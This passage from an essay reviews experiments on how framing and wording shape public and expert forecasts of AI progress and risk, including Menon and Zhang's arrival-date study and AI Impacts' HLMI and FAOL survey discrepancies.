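Participants would then estimate how long a task the models can complete today and will be able to complete in one year and in five years. They would also choose between drawings of a steady line, a line that steepens, a line with jumps and a line that flattens. This would measure beliefs about speed, smoothness and end point separately, whereas a question about whether AI will match teachers in 10 to 20 years combines them. Because people underestimate exponential growth, half the participants should instead estimate when the models will reach a given task length. Questions about control, responsibility and regulation would come afterwards so they could not influence the forecasts, and the researchers would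 analyse each one separately.

The results would be easier to interpret if some participants read about slower progress, say from one hour to two. If their forecasts were no lower than everyone else's, the questions would be too insensitive to detect an effect of wording either. If their forecasts were lower, the researchers could express the effect of a verb as a fraction of the effect of a real difference in progress. Hou and colleagues could not make this comparison for forecasts with the risk articles they used.

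The other comparison would address information leakage. The researchers would tell half of the participants that a computer had picked the opening sentence at random from a list, so the choice revealed nothing about what the writer knew. If "emerged" led people to expect jumps only when they thought a journalist had chosen the word, they would be drawing a conclusion about the journalist. If it had the same effect when they thought a computer had chosen it, the effect would come from the word's associations, and it would be much easier to call the effect a mistake. The researchers would have to check that people believed the explanation, since fewer than half of the MIT participants believed what they were told about the manipulative chatbot.

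If the verbs had the average effect of metaphors, 0.11 standard deviations, the experiment would need about 1,300 people per version, or roughly 9,100 for all seven. If they affected forecasts as strongly as metaphorical words seem to affect beliefs (0.27), about 215 people per version would be enough, or 1,500 in total. These totals are for a single main forecast. Testing many outcomes, the slower record or the computer-chosen sentences would each require more participants. Researchers could start more cheaply by comparing only the early and late maturation versions, which are predicted to have opposite effects, and asking the same people for their forecasts again a month later.

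## Experiments on telling the public how near or how risky advanced AI is

Some researchers have varied what they tell people about AI, not just the wording. They tell some people that advanced AI will arrive within two years and others that it is decades away, or describe its dangers to one group and its benefits to another. Because the content differs, someone who responds to it needn't be making a mistake. These experiments measure how much a substantial claim about AI's future changes people's views, and a single verb such as "grew" would probably change them less.

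### Job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of giving people an arrival date for advanced AI in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), published in The Journal of Politics. In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses, and each group saw a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). They also read that advances in machine learning and robotics could replace workers such as software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The fourth group received no forecast.

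Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about job loss, and gave their views on policies such as retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income. People who read an earlier date were generally no more worried or supportive of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, people who had read any forecast were more concerned about technological unemployment than people who had read none, but their policy preferences were the same. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), readers expected automation somewhat sooner, but not by enough to change their outlook meaningfully.

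Menon and Zhang found that only the group that read about disruption in 2060 was significantly more worried than the control group. They had drawn on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, so a threat two years away should be more alarming than one 36 years away. They suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent disruption.

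If that is right, people were not simply replacing their own expected date with the experts' date. Someone who thinks a machine will take her job in 2045 should find a forecast of 2060 reassuring. The later date is bad news only for someone who had expected to keep her job longer or had never thought about losing it. But the experiment didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation is still a guess.

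The 2060 result may also be partly due to chance. Four equal groups would have about 610 people each, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. Combining the three forecast groups lowers that threshold to about 0.13, which could be why only the combined comparison and one of the dates gave clear results. The results don't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026 did. The American experiment is good evidence that bringing the date forward by decades has no large effect on worry, but it can't rule out a small one. Choi (2023) did find that people saw greater risks in AI when its effects were near, though not greater benefits.

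Three earlier experiments, summarised in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019), also found no effect on policy views. Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation, but their support for policies to prepare workers did not increase and their opposition to globalisation did not decrease. People may still take such messages seriously, since someone can expect to lose her job but think that a basic income costs too much or that the government would run retraining badly.

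### Information people can check

Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn", but employers in the tax business were less so in an experiment reported in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025). Firms estimated the share of tasks in particular occupations that technology could automate. The control group's estimates barely changed, while firms that received information about specific occupations raised theirs. Those that read about tax advisers and auditors also raised their estimates for tax clerks.

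The researchers modelled this as a combination of new information and earlier belief. In its simplest form, such a model is

new estimate = old estimate + w × (information − old estimate)

where w is the weight a person gives to the information, from 0 to 1. If a firm thinks that technology could automate 30 per cent of a clerk's tasks, reads a figure of 70 per cent and gives it a weight of 0.5, its new estimate is 50 per cent. A worker who expects automation in 2050 and reads that experts say 2030 will move only to 2049 if she gives their forecast a weight of 0.05. These weights are invented, but a difference of this kind would explain why one group seems open-minded and the other stubborn. A tax firm can compare a claim about auditing with what its own auditors do all day, but a nurse has no way to check a forecast about 2030.

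In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) had some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom use generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. Using it improved people's attitudes to the technology and did not make them feel more at risk, but they became more supportive of progressive social policy. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, concern rose but policy support stayed the same, so a change in one does not reliably predict a change in the other.

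### Articles about benefits and dangers

Messages about whether AI is good or bad have had clearer effects than messages about when it will arrive. In May 2024, American researchers gave some participants in a national survey one of two versions of a mock news article, each a little over 400 words long. One version described how AI could improve diagnoses, make work more efficient, help the police through facial recognition and tailor lessons to each pupil. The other covered the same subjects but stressed the dangers, warning for instance that students might no longer learn to write. A control group read only a short definition of AI.

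Participants then rated how AI would affect jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). The article on benefits raised the average rating by 0.40 points, and the article on risks lowered it by 0.80. Support for developing AI also rose with the article on benefits and fell with the article on risks. The article on risks raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the article on benefits didn't reduce it.

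The survey ended early for anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The final article groups had 829 and 877 people, and the control group had 1,330. If impatient people tend to have different opinions about AI, removing them only from the article groups would bias comparisons with the control group. Both article groups faced the same rule, so the 1.2-point gap between them is more trustworthy than either group's difference from the control group.

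One-sentence messages seem to have much less effect than full articles. In an experiment that Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021, 58 per cent of people who read no message supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those who read a sentence about its benefits and 55 per cent of those who read a sentence about its dangers. The full articles were longer and made several separate claims, so a reader who was not persuaded by the claim about policing might still accept the one about schools.

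*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment conducted in August 2025 with 862 participants living in Germany. All of them read about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version emphasised progress and the benefits to society, and the other emphasised uncertainty, possible harm and accountability. The researchers also varied the description of the chatbot, stressing its warmth and empathy, its precision and objectivity, or neither. Although the chatbot's reported performance was the same in every version, participants trusted AI more after reading the progress version, and the machine-like description, which stressed precision and objectivity, raised trust further.

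Another 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in a progress or a risk version, and then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some used "Kai", with a human picture and a warm style, and others used "InfoBot", with a picture of a chip and a factual style. The article's framing affected ratings of the chatbot only indirectly. People who had read the progress version were less afraid of AI, and less fearful people rated the chatbot more favourably. But the researchers randomised only which article people read, not how afraid they were. People who like technology may be both less afraid of AI and more generous to a chatbot, which would make fear seem to affect the ratings more than it did.

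The quality of the answers is also a concern. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same response to every question in more than one block, but found this would remove about three-quarters of the participants. They raised the limit to five blocks before analysing the data. The change was reasonable, but it probably left in some careless answers, which would tend to hide real effects. Silva Luna and colleagues call the effects they found modest.

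### Extinction and present harms

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as reproducing social biases or spreading misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each treatment group saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across the three sets.

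Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had seen. The best evidence that existential risk distracts people from immediate harms came from the experiment in May, where those who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger experiment in June, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The p-value of 0.45 implies a 95 per cent interval from about −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May.

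However, the critics are worried about attention, and asking people to rate a harm draws their attention to it. A reader of an article on extinction may forget about biased hiring software until a survey mentions it, and then truthfully say she is very concerned. Governments could also be distracted even if the public isn't, because a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns six to catastrophic risks has four left for everything else, however worried she is about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence about individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

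Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), whose organisations include the Seismic Foundation and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that warnings about extinction don't mobilise people. They say people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. They argue that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more, and report message tests in support.

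### Political statements and petitions

Concern about jobs doesn't easily turn into political action either. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either no statement or a three-paragraph statement by a fictional politician, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced version combined the two.

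In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. When people explained their answer, those who had read the pessimistic statement were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, though some may have been repeating what they had just read. The statements also combined a prediction about jobs with a politician's promise to act, so the experiment can't show which of the two readers responded to.

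The statements had less predictable effects on support for specific policies. All three, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulating or breaking up large technology companies, for redistribution and for education. Simply reading about AI may have made people want the government to act. Battiston and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions such as an automation tax, but not for ordinary redistribution.

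Participants could also choose a Change.org petition to support. In the control group, 45 per cent said they would sign one. Reading a statement that wasn't pessimistic lowered this by about 3 percentage points. The claim in the paper's subtitle that politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people seems broader than this result. Only about 3 per cent of all participants went on to sign a petition, so saying they would sign was a poor predictor of whether they did.

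People who already had favourable beliefs about the technologies responded more to the pessimistic statement, and people with unfavourable beliefs responded more to the optimistic one. If people accepted only the messages that suited them, the pattern would be reversed. Optimists may have heard fewer of the arguments against AI, or their opinions may have had further to fall.

### Attitudes and beliefs about capability

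The studies use different scales, but dividing each change by the full range of its scale allows a rough comparison.

| Message | Outcome | Change | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article on benefits | Expected effects on jobs, health and other areas (1–7) | +0.40 | 7% |
| Article on risks | Expected effects on jobs, health and other areas (1–7) | −0.80 | 13% |
| Article on risks | Support for regulation (1–7) | +0.21 | 4% |
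| Headlines on existential risk | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | +0.25 | 6% |
| Headlines on existential risk | AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–10) | +0.31 | 3% |
| Pessimistic statement | Wants politicians to intervene (yes or no) | +6.7 points | 7% |
| Optimistic statement | Wants politicians to intervene (yes or no) | −2.6 points | 3% |

Even articles that presented only one side shifted people's answers by less than a seventh of the scale. Both rows on headlines come from the June experiment, but the effect, as a share of the scale, was nearly twice as large on the five-point scale as on the ten-point one. The effect on the ten-point scale was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The choice of scale can therefore matter as much as the differences between some of these messages.

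Only the headline experiments asked about capability by name, and they combined it with what AI will actually do. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Someone who thinks that AI will soon be able to help a person make a biological weapon, but that governments will prevent this, can't express both judgements in one rating. Hoes and Gilardi recognised that their measure might mix different judgements, and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Believing that AI could cause a catastrophe also doesn't imply a particular view of how well it will write software or do research next year.

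The article on benefits and risks asked whether AI's effects would be good or bad, which isn't a measure of capability either. An AI system that replaced every radiologist would be extremely capable, but a participant might still rate its effect on jobs as 1 out of 7. Menon and Zhang came closer to measuring how people expect AI to progress when they asked when machines would take over jobs, and the answers barely changed. But that date also depends on wages, laws and employers' habits. In Hou and colleagues' experiment, articles on catastrophic risk similarly changed opinions about safety but not forecasts about AI replacing workers.

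A better measure of the trajectory people expect would name a task. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a spring 2026 survey that asked members of the public about METR's time horizons at 80 per cent success. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The public's median forecasts were that the horizon would reach 3 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours in 2037. Someone who held both views would expect the horizon to double in about eight months, and each further doubling to take roughly seven years. The two medians may come from different people, but they suggest that many people do not have a single growth curve in mind. A message about AI's progress could therefore change the answer to one of these questions without affecting the other.

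### What the dates mean now

Most of this evidence comes from 2024. When Menon and Zhang ran their experiment that March, a claim that AI would replace teachers and software engineers by 2026 may have sounded absurd to someone who had seen a chatbot fail at simple sums. AI systems' time horizons have since risen from minutes to many hours, and people who have watched them write whole programs may now take a two-year forecast more seriously. But someone who remembers hearing that AI would take her job by 2026, and still has it, may trust the next forecast less.

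The 2024 comparisons between groups are still valid for people at that time because researchers assigned the messages at random. It is much less certain that the effects would be the same size today. To repeat the arrival-date experiment, researchers would have to replace 2026 with about 2028 and ask whether participants believe the forecast.

These experiments also don't show how long the effects last. Participants answered within minutes of reading, and the two German surveys took about 9 and 14 minutes on average. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their survey can't track how a person's views change over time.

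Two newer trials could help, but neither has results in the public registry of study plans. *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026) is a registered study of how beliefs about technological progress affect people's decisions about learning. It was due to finish on 30 September 2026, and its design is hidden so that participants can't see it. If the researchers change those beliefs and measure the change, the study could provide the most direct evidence yet on expected trajectories.

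Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another explains how it can make them more productive, and the control video is about an unrelated topic in economics. Independently of the video, half of the participants see the words "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before questions about the future labour market, and the other half see the questions without that phrase.

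## Question wording in surveys of AI experts and forecasters

Messages about the arrival of advanced AI usually cite experts, whose forecasts also depend on how researchers ask for them. Most of the evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The project randomly assigns respondents different versions of some questions. The versions vary the event to be forecast or the form of the answer. None describes AI as growing, emerging or maturing, so they test the effect of question wording but not of metaphor.

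### Every task or every occupation

Two of the questions are about when machines outperform people at everything. One defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when machines can do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. The other defines full automation of labour (FAOL) as the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

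In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of a year and a probability. The curve shows how likely that person thinks the event is by each year. They then average everyone's curves, and the dates in the table are the years in which the average curve reaches 50 per cent.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap | FAOL wait ÷ HLMI wait |
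|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

AI Impacts ran the last survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The forecast dates for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates fell below sixty years for the first time, but only because both dates moved closer to the present. The gap was proportionally wider than in any earlier survey. The wait for FAOL was 2.7 times as long as the wait for HLMI in 2016, and 4.1 times as long in 2024.

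On a literal reading of the definitions, full automation of labour (FAOL) can't come after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). If machines can do every task, they can do every task that a nurse or a plumber does, so the probability of FAOL by any given year should be at least as high as the probability of HLMI by that year. But in the 2023 survey, the average forecast probability of HLMI reached 50 per cent in 2047, while that of FAOL reached 10 per cent in 2037 and 50 per cent only in 2116.

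The gap doesn't seem to come only from people who think a few jobs will resist automation for centuries. Their answers would mostly affect the later part of the average curve, but the gap is also large in the early part. In 2023, the curve reached a 10 per cent chance of HLMI after 4 years and of FAOL after 14 years, more than three times as long.

### Possible explanations for the gap

Respondents may think of an occupation as more than a set of tasks. "Every task" may bring to mind the short, well-defined problems on which researchers test their models, while "surgeon" may bring to mind someone in an operating theatre who also has to reassure a patient and deal with a power cut. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Reassuring a patient and holding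 a scalpel are both tasks, so these associations would explain the gap without justifying it. The two questions would draw attention to different parts of the same subject, much as in emphasis framing.

The preceding questions also differ. Respondents asked about FAOL had first estimated when four occupations would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They had also named an existing job that they expected to be among the last that machines could do, and estimated when that would happen. Anyone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate is likely to give a late date for all jobs. The jobs they named were most often in computer and mathematical work (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77) and health care (56). AI researchers may have picked jobs like their own because they know best what makes those jobs difficult. Since then, programming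 and mathematics have been among the areas where AI has improved fastest.

People asked when HLMI would arrive did not go through this sequence, but only they were told to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a world war could therefore consistently give an earlier date for HLMI than for FAOL.

This can't plausibly explain the whole gap. Suppose that respondents gave FAOL a 15 per cent chance by 2047, which is where a straight line between the two published points for FAOL would put it. They gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance by then if science continues undisturbed, and under the same condition FAOL should be at least as likely. The overall chance of FAOL by 2047 is then at least

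50% × chance of no major disruption

This probability could be as low as 15 per cent only if the chance of no major disruption were at most 30 per cent. AI researchers would then have to believe that a catastrophe for science within 24 years was more likely than not, and there is no sign that most of them do.

The preprint also suggests that people may have read the question about occupations as asking when employers will replace every worker, despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Hospitals and courts change slowly, so that reading would produce much later dates.

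Finally, respondents may not notice that HLMI almost implies FAOL. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for HLMI and 774 for FAOL. If these were mostly different people, as seems likely from the numbers, few had a chance to compare their answers. Researchers could test this by putting both definitions on the same page. If the gap disappeared, people had overlooked the connection, and if it remained, they probably meant different things by the two terms. They could also test the effect of the preceding questions by asking half of the respondents the occupation questions before the HLMI question.

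Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they would call it a framing effect to the extent that HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Portfolio reports that it was still unexplained in 2024. The gap is a less clear case of framing because the definition, the preceding questions and one instruction all differ, unlike in the disease problem, where only the description of the outcomes changed.

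Whatever its cause, the gap is larger than the change in forecasts between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers answered these about fourteen months apart, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier and that of FAOL 48 years earlier. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks gave an expected date 69 years later, so a newspaper could cite the same survey to report that machines will overtake people by 2047 or that jobs will last into the next century.

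Grace and colleagues also estimated timelines indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, then extrapolated that rate. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. However, each projection is for a single area, and the last area to reach human level would take longer than the median one.

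### Years or probabilities

AI Impacts also randomised the form of the answer. In the fixed-years form, respondents received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that the event would happen by the end of each. In the fixed-probabilities form, they received three probabilities (10, 50 and 90 per cent) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one.

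Both forms ask for points on the same curve. Suppose a researcher believes that the chance of HLMI not having arrived halves every 24 years. The chance that it will arrive within t years is then

1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 24)

She should answer as follows.

| Form | What the survey gives her | What she answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 10, 20 and 50 years | 25%, 44% and 76% |
| Fixed probabilities | 10%, 50% and 90% | 4, 24 and 80 years |

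All six points lie on one curve, which crosses 50 per cent at 24 years. If respondents held definite beliefs and reported them accurately, two large random groups would produce the same curve whichever form of the question they answered.

The fixed-years form has produced later dates in all three surveys from 2016 to 2023. In 2023, the 50 per cent point for HLMI was 34 years away among respondents who gave probabilities and 17 years away among those who gave years. This comparison isolates the effect of framing better than the gap between HLMI and FAOL does, because both groups considered the same event with the same definition.

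This could happen in several ways. People may hesitate to give high probabilities to an unprecedented event, and because the curve is fairly flat in the middle, even modest caution can move the date a long way. If the researcher in the example answered 40 per cent for 20 years and 60 for 50 years, instead of 44 and 76, a straight line between her answers would cross 50 per cent at 35 years instead of 24. The periods may also influence people. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that the designers think this range is reasonable and save her high probabilities for the end of it. In the other form, she may write down round numbers such as 10 or 20 years without considering how much probability she is leaving for later.

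The direction matches that of the Swiss experiment on COVID-19, in which students underestimated the number of infections after a fixed time but not the time until infections reached a fixed number. The match may be a coincidence, because the students were calculating the result of a known growth rate, while the AI researchers were expressing uncertainty about an event that may not follow any growth curve.

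Each respondent saw the same form throughout the survey, so the results can't show how many people would contradict themselves if they answered in both. Asking the same people again in the other form a few weeks later would show this. Recontacting them is possible, as researchers did so for a 2019 survey described in Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which included people from the 2016 survey and matched 49 of them individually. But a three-year gap would be too long for a test of wording, since people's real opinions could change in that time.

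Nobody knows which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, as Grace and colleagues say in the preprint. They give the two forms equal weight, which is a reasonable way to avoid choosing but doesn't ensure that the combined date is right. If people who give probabilities are well calibrated and people who give years are not, averaging their answers makes the forecast worse.

The surveys' questions about specific tasks could eventually help to settle this, because they also used both forms to ask when AI would be able to do things like fold laundry or build a payment-processing website. Once enough of the predicted dates have passed, researchers could check which group came closer. But the fixed-probabilities form tends to produce earlier dates, so if AI progressed faster than nearly everyone expected, that form would score better even if it was no better at drawing out what people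 knew.

A change in question form can look like a change in opinion. The combined date for HLMI in 2022 was 2060. The 2023 date would have been 2057 if the survey had used only the fixed-years form, and 2040 if it had used only the fixed-probabilities form. Depending on the form, a journalist comparing the two surveys could have reported that experts had hardly changed their minds or that their forecast had moved twenty years earlier. Readers who then treated the change as a trend, as in the experiments on revised climate forecasts, would expect the next date to be earlier still.

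AI Impacts avoids this problem by using both forms in every survey and changing little else. Almost all the questions in its 2023 survey were identical to those of 2016 and 2022 (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Among people who answered the fixed-probabilities form, the shift towards earlier dates for HLMI between 2022 and 2023 was much larger than chance would explain (p = 0.0001). Changes between surveys are therefore better evidence about researchers' opinions than any single date.

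### How analysts combine the answers

The published date also depends on how analysts process the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis for AI Impacts, notes that analysts must decide how to fit a curve to each person's three points and then how to combine the curves.

The 2016 survey shows how much the method of combining answers can matter. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) lists the median answers for FAOL as 50 years for a 10 per cent chance, 100 years for a 50 per cent chance and 200 years for a 90 per cent chance. But the average curve for the same survey reaches 50 per cent in 2136, 120 years after the survey. A median depends only on the middle answer, while an average of curves also depends on how late the latest answers are, because someone who expects FAOL in a thousand years lowers the average probability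 for centuries. The question format may also explain part of the difference, since the median answers are in the format of the fixed-probabilities form, while the average curve includes both forms.

An analyst could also pool the answers about HLMI and FAOL into a single forecast, which for the 2023 survey would fall between 2047 and 2116. That wouldn't show that the true date lies between the two. If most respondents misread one of the questions, the best estimate would be the answer to the other.

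### Three wordings of a question about extinction

In 2023, AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One was about how likely future AI advances were to cause this, and another was about how likely they were to cause it within the next 100 years. The third was about how likely it was to result from humans' inability to control advanced AI systems.

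The two narrower questions should not receive higher probabilities than the general one, because a catastrophe that AI causes within the next 100 years, or through loss of control, is also a catastrophe that AI causes. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10 per cent was lower for the question about the next 100 years (41 per cent) than for the general question (47 per cent), but it was higher for the question about losing control (51 per cent).

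The difference between 47 and 51 per cent could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09 in a simple comparison), so it isn't firm evidence of a contradiction. If it is real, the most likely reason is that "inability to control" describes a specific way a catastrophe could happen. Respondents who read only "future AI advances" have to think of the possible ways themselves, and may miss some.

It is also unclear how far the time limit explains the lower figure for the next 100 years. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the limit explained some of the difference between the versions, but considered it "far-fetched" that much of the risk was more than a century away. Expecting HLMI by 2047 but placing a large part of the danger after 2123 does seem odd, though someone who thinks that people will lose power to machines very gradually could hold both views.

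All respondents also received a fourth question, which asked them to assume that HLMI will exist and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 per cent, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was 9 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent for that question. If anything, the mean should have been higher, because the fourth question assumes that HLMI arrives and "extremely bad" could include disasters short of extinction.

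The format may explain this. A person who has no idea how likely extinction is can write "50 per cent" in a single box to mean "I don't know". If she has to fill five boxes that add up to 100, writing 50 for the worst outcome leaves only 50 for the other four, and she may realise that she doesn't mean it. Answers of 50 per cent that mean "I don't know" would affect the mean much more than the median.

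AI Impacts argues in its *FAQ* on the survey's methodology that the finding is robust, because four differently worded questions received similar answers in 2023, with a median of 5 per cent for three of them and 10 per cent for the fourth. This argument is fair for the claim that at least half of the respondents saw a chance of 5 per cent or more. It is less convincing for more precise claims, because the highest median is twice the others and the means differ by nearly as much.

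Medians can also exaggerate changes in opinion when people prefer round numbers. In December 2024, according to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question about extinction risk was 10 per cent, up from 5 the year before, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3. In 2023, 47 per cent of respondents had given an answer of 10 or more, so a further 3 per cent were enough to move the median from 5 to 10. The doubling of the median is therefore a misleading summary of how most respondents' opinions changed.

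Wording seems to have mattered little for the 2024 mean. When AI Impacts pooled answers to the three versions from 1,489 people, the mean was 18.2 per cent, almost the same as for the general version alone. Of these people, 51 per cent gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

Portfolio cites another study, in which only 3 per cent of more than 4,000 AI researchers named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. The two studies don't contradict each other, because someone can see a 10 per cent chance of disaster and still be more worried about fake videos, which she considers almost certain. But a campaigner can cite either study, depending on whether she wants to show that researchers fear extinction or that they don't.

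Some changes of wording make little difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and showed half of the respondents an additional example of such research, about bias in AI systems. Both halves gave about the same answers. People could probably judge the general idea of safety research without much help from the examples, whereas few have a ready estimate of the probability of extinction.

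### Very small probabilities

Answer formats may matter even more when probabilities are very small. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute published a large study of existential risks by Ezra Karger and colleagues. Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of other unlikely events.

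Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between one chance in 20 and one in 20 million. No effect of metaphor in the experiments on crime, share prices or AI comes close to this, although a scale from 0 to 100% would hardly allow it.

People who think extinction is extremely unlikely have trouble expressing this as a percentage. One chance in 20 million is 0.000005 per cent, which few people would type into a box. Many will write 1 or 5 per cent to mean "very unlikely". A list of example odds, such as the chance of dying in a particular kind of accident, helps them distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in a million. But the list may also lead people to choose a tiny number because they think the researchers expect one. The experiment shows that the public's answers are unreliable, but it does not establish that the lower ones are closer to the truth.

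Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect could influence their respondents, though they think that knowledge of AI and mathematical training may reduce it. They also report that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, contrary to what they would expect if experience with small probabilities lowered estimates. This is weak evidence, because people who already consider AI dangerous have more reason to think about its risks. A proper test would be to show the example odds to a random half of the researchers.

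Comparing different surveys can't replace such a test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University that adapted AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023. The Harvard respondents chose a range instead of writing a number, and their question had an added remark about AI progress being "unimpeded". They had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, and they answered more than two years after the AI researchers. Any of these differences could have raised the estimates, and their effects can't be separated using the survey's data.

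### Slow, moderate or rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). One question presented slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. This comes closer to asking people for a trajectory than a question about HLMI does.

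*Introducing LEAP*, the institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 per cent chance. In that scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, reduces years of research to days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The experts gave a 28 per cent chance to the slow scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. If the three figures add up to 100, the moderate scenario received 49 per cent.

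A commenter objected that this misreported the answers. The question had asked which scenario would best match what happens, not whether everything in that scenario would happen. Reality could be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one even if AI had not cured cancer.

The two readings can produce very different numbers from the same beliefs. Suppose an expert gives each of the four achievements in the rapid scenario a 60 per cent chance, independently of the others. The chance of all four is

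0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13

If she thinks any three of the four would make "rapid" the best match, she could answer the institute's question with about 48 per cent. A reader of the post would then wrongly conclude that she gives a 48 per cent chance to cures for cancer and all the other achievements together. The achievements aren't actually independent, since a system that can do one is more likely to be able to do the others. This narrows the gap between her answer and the probability she gives to all four, but doesn't eliminate it.

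The commenter later reported that the institute had corrected the wording. The mistake was in the description of the results, so the public could receive a different claim however carefully the experts answered.

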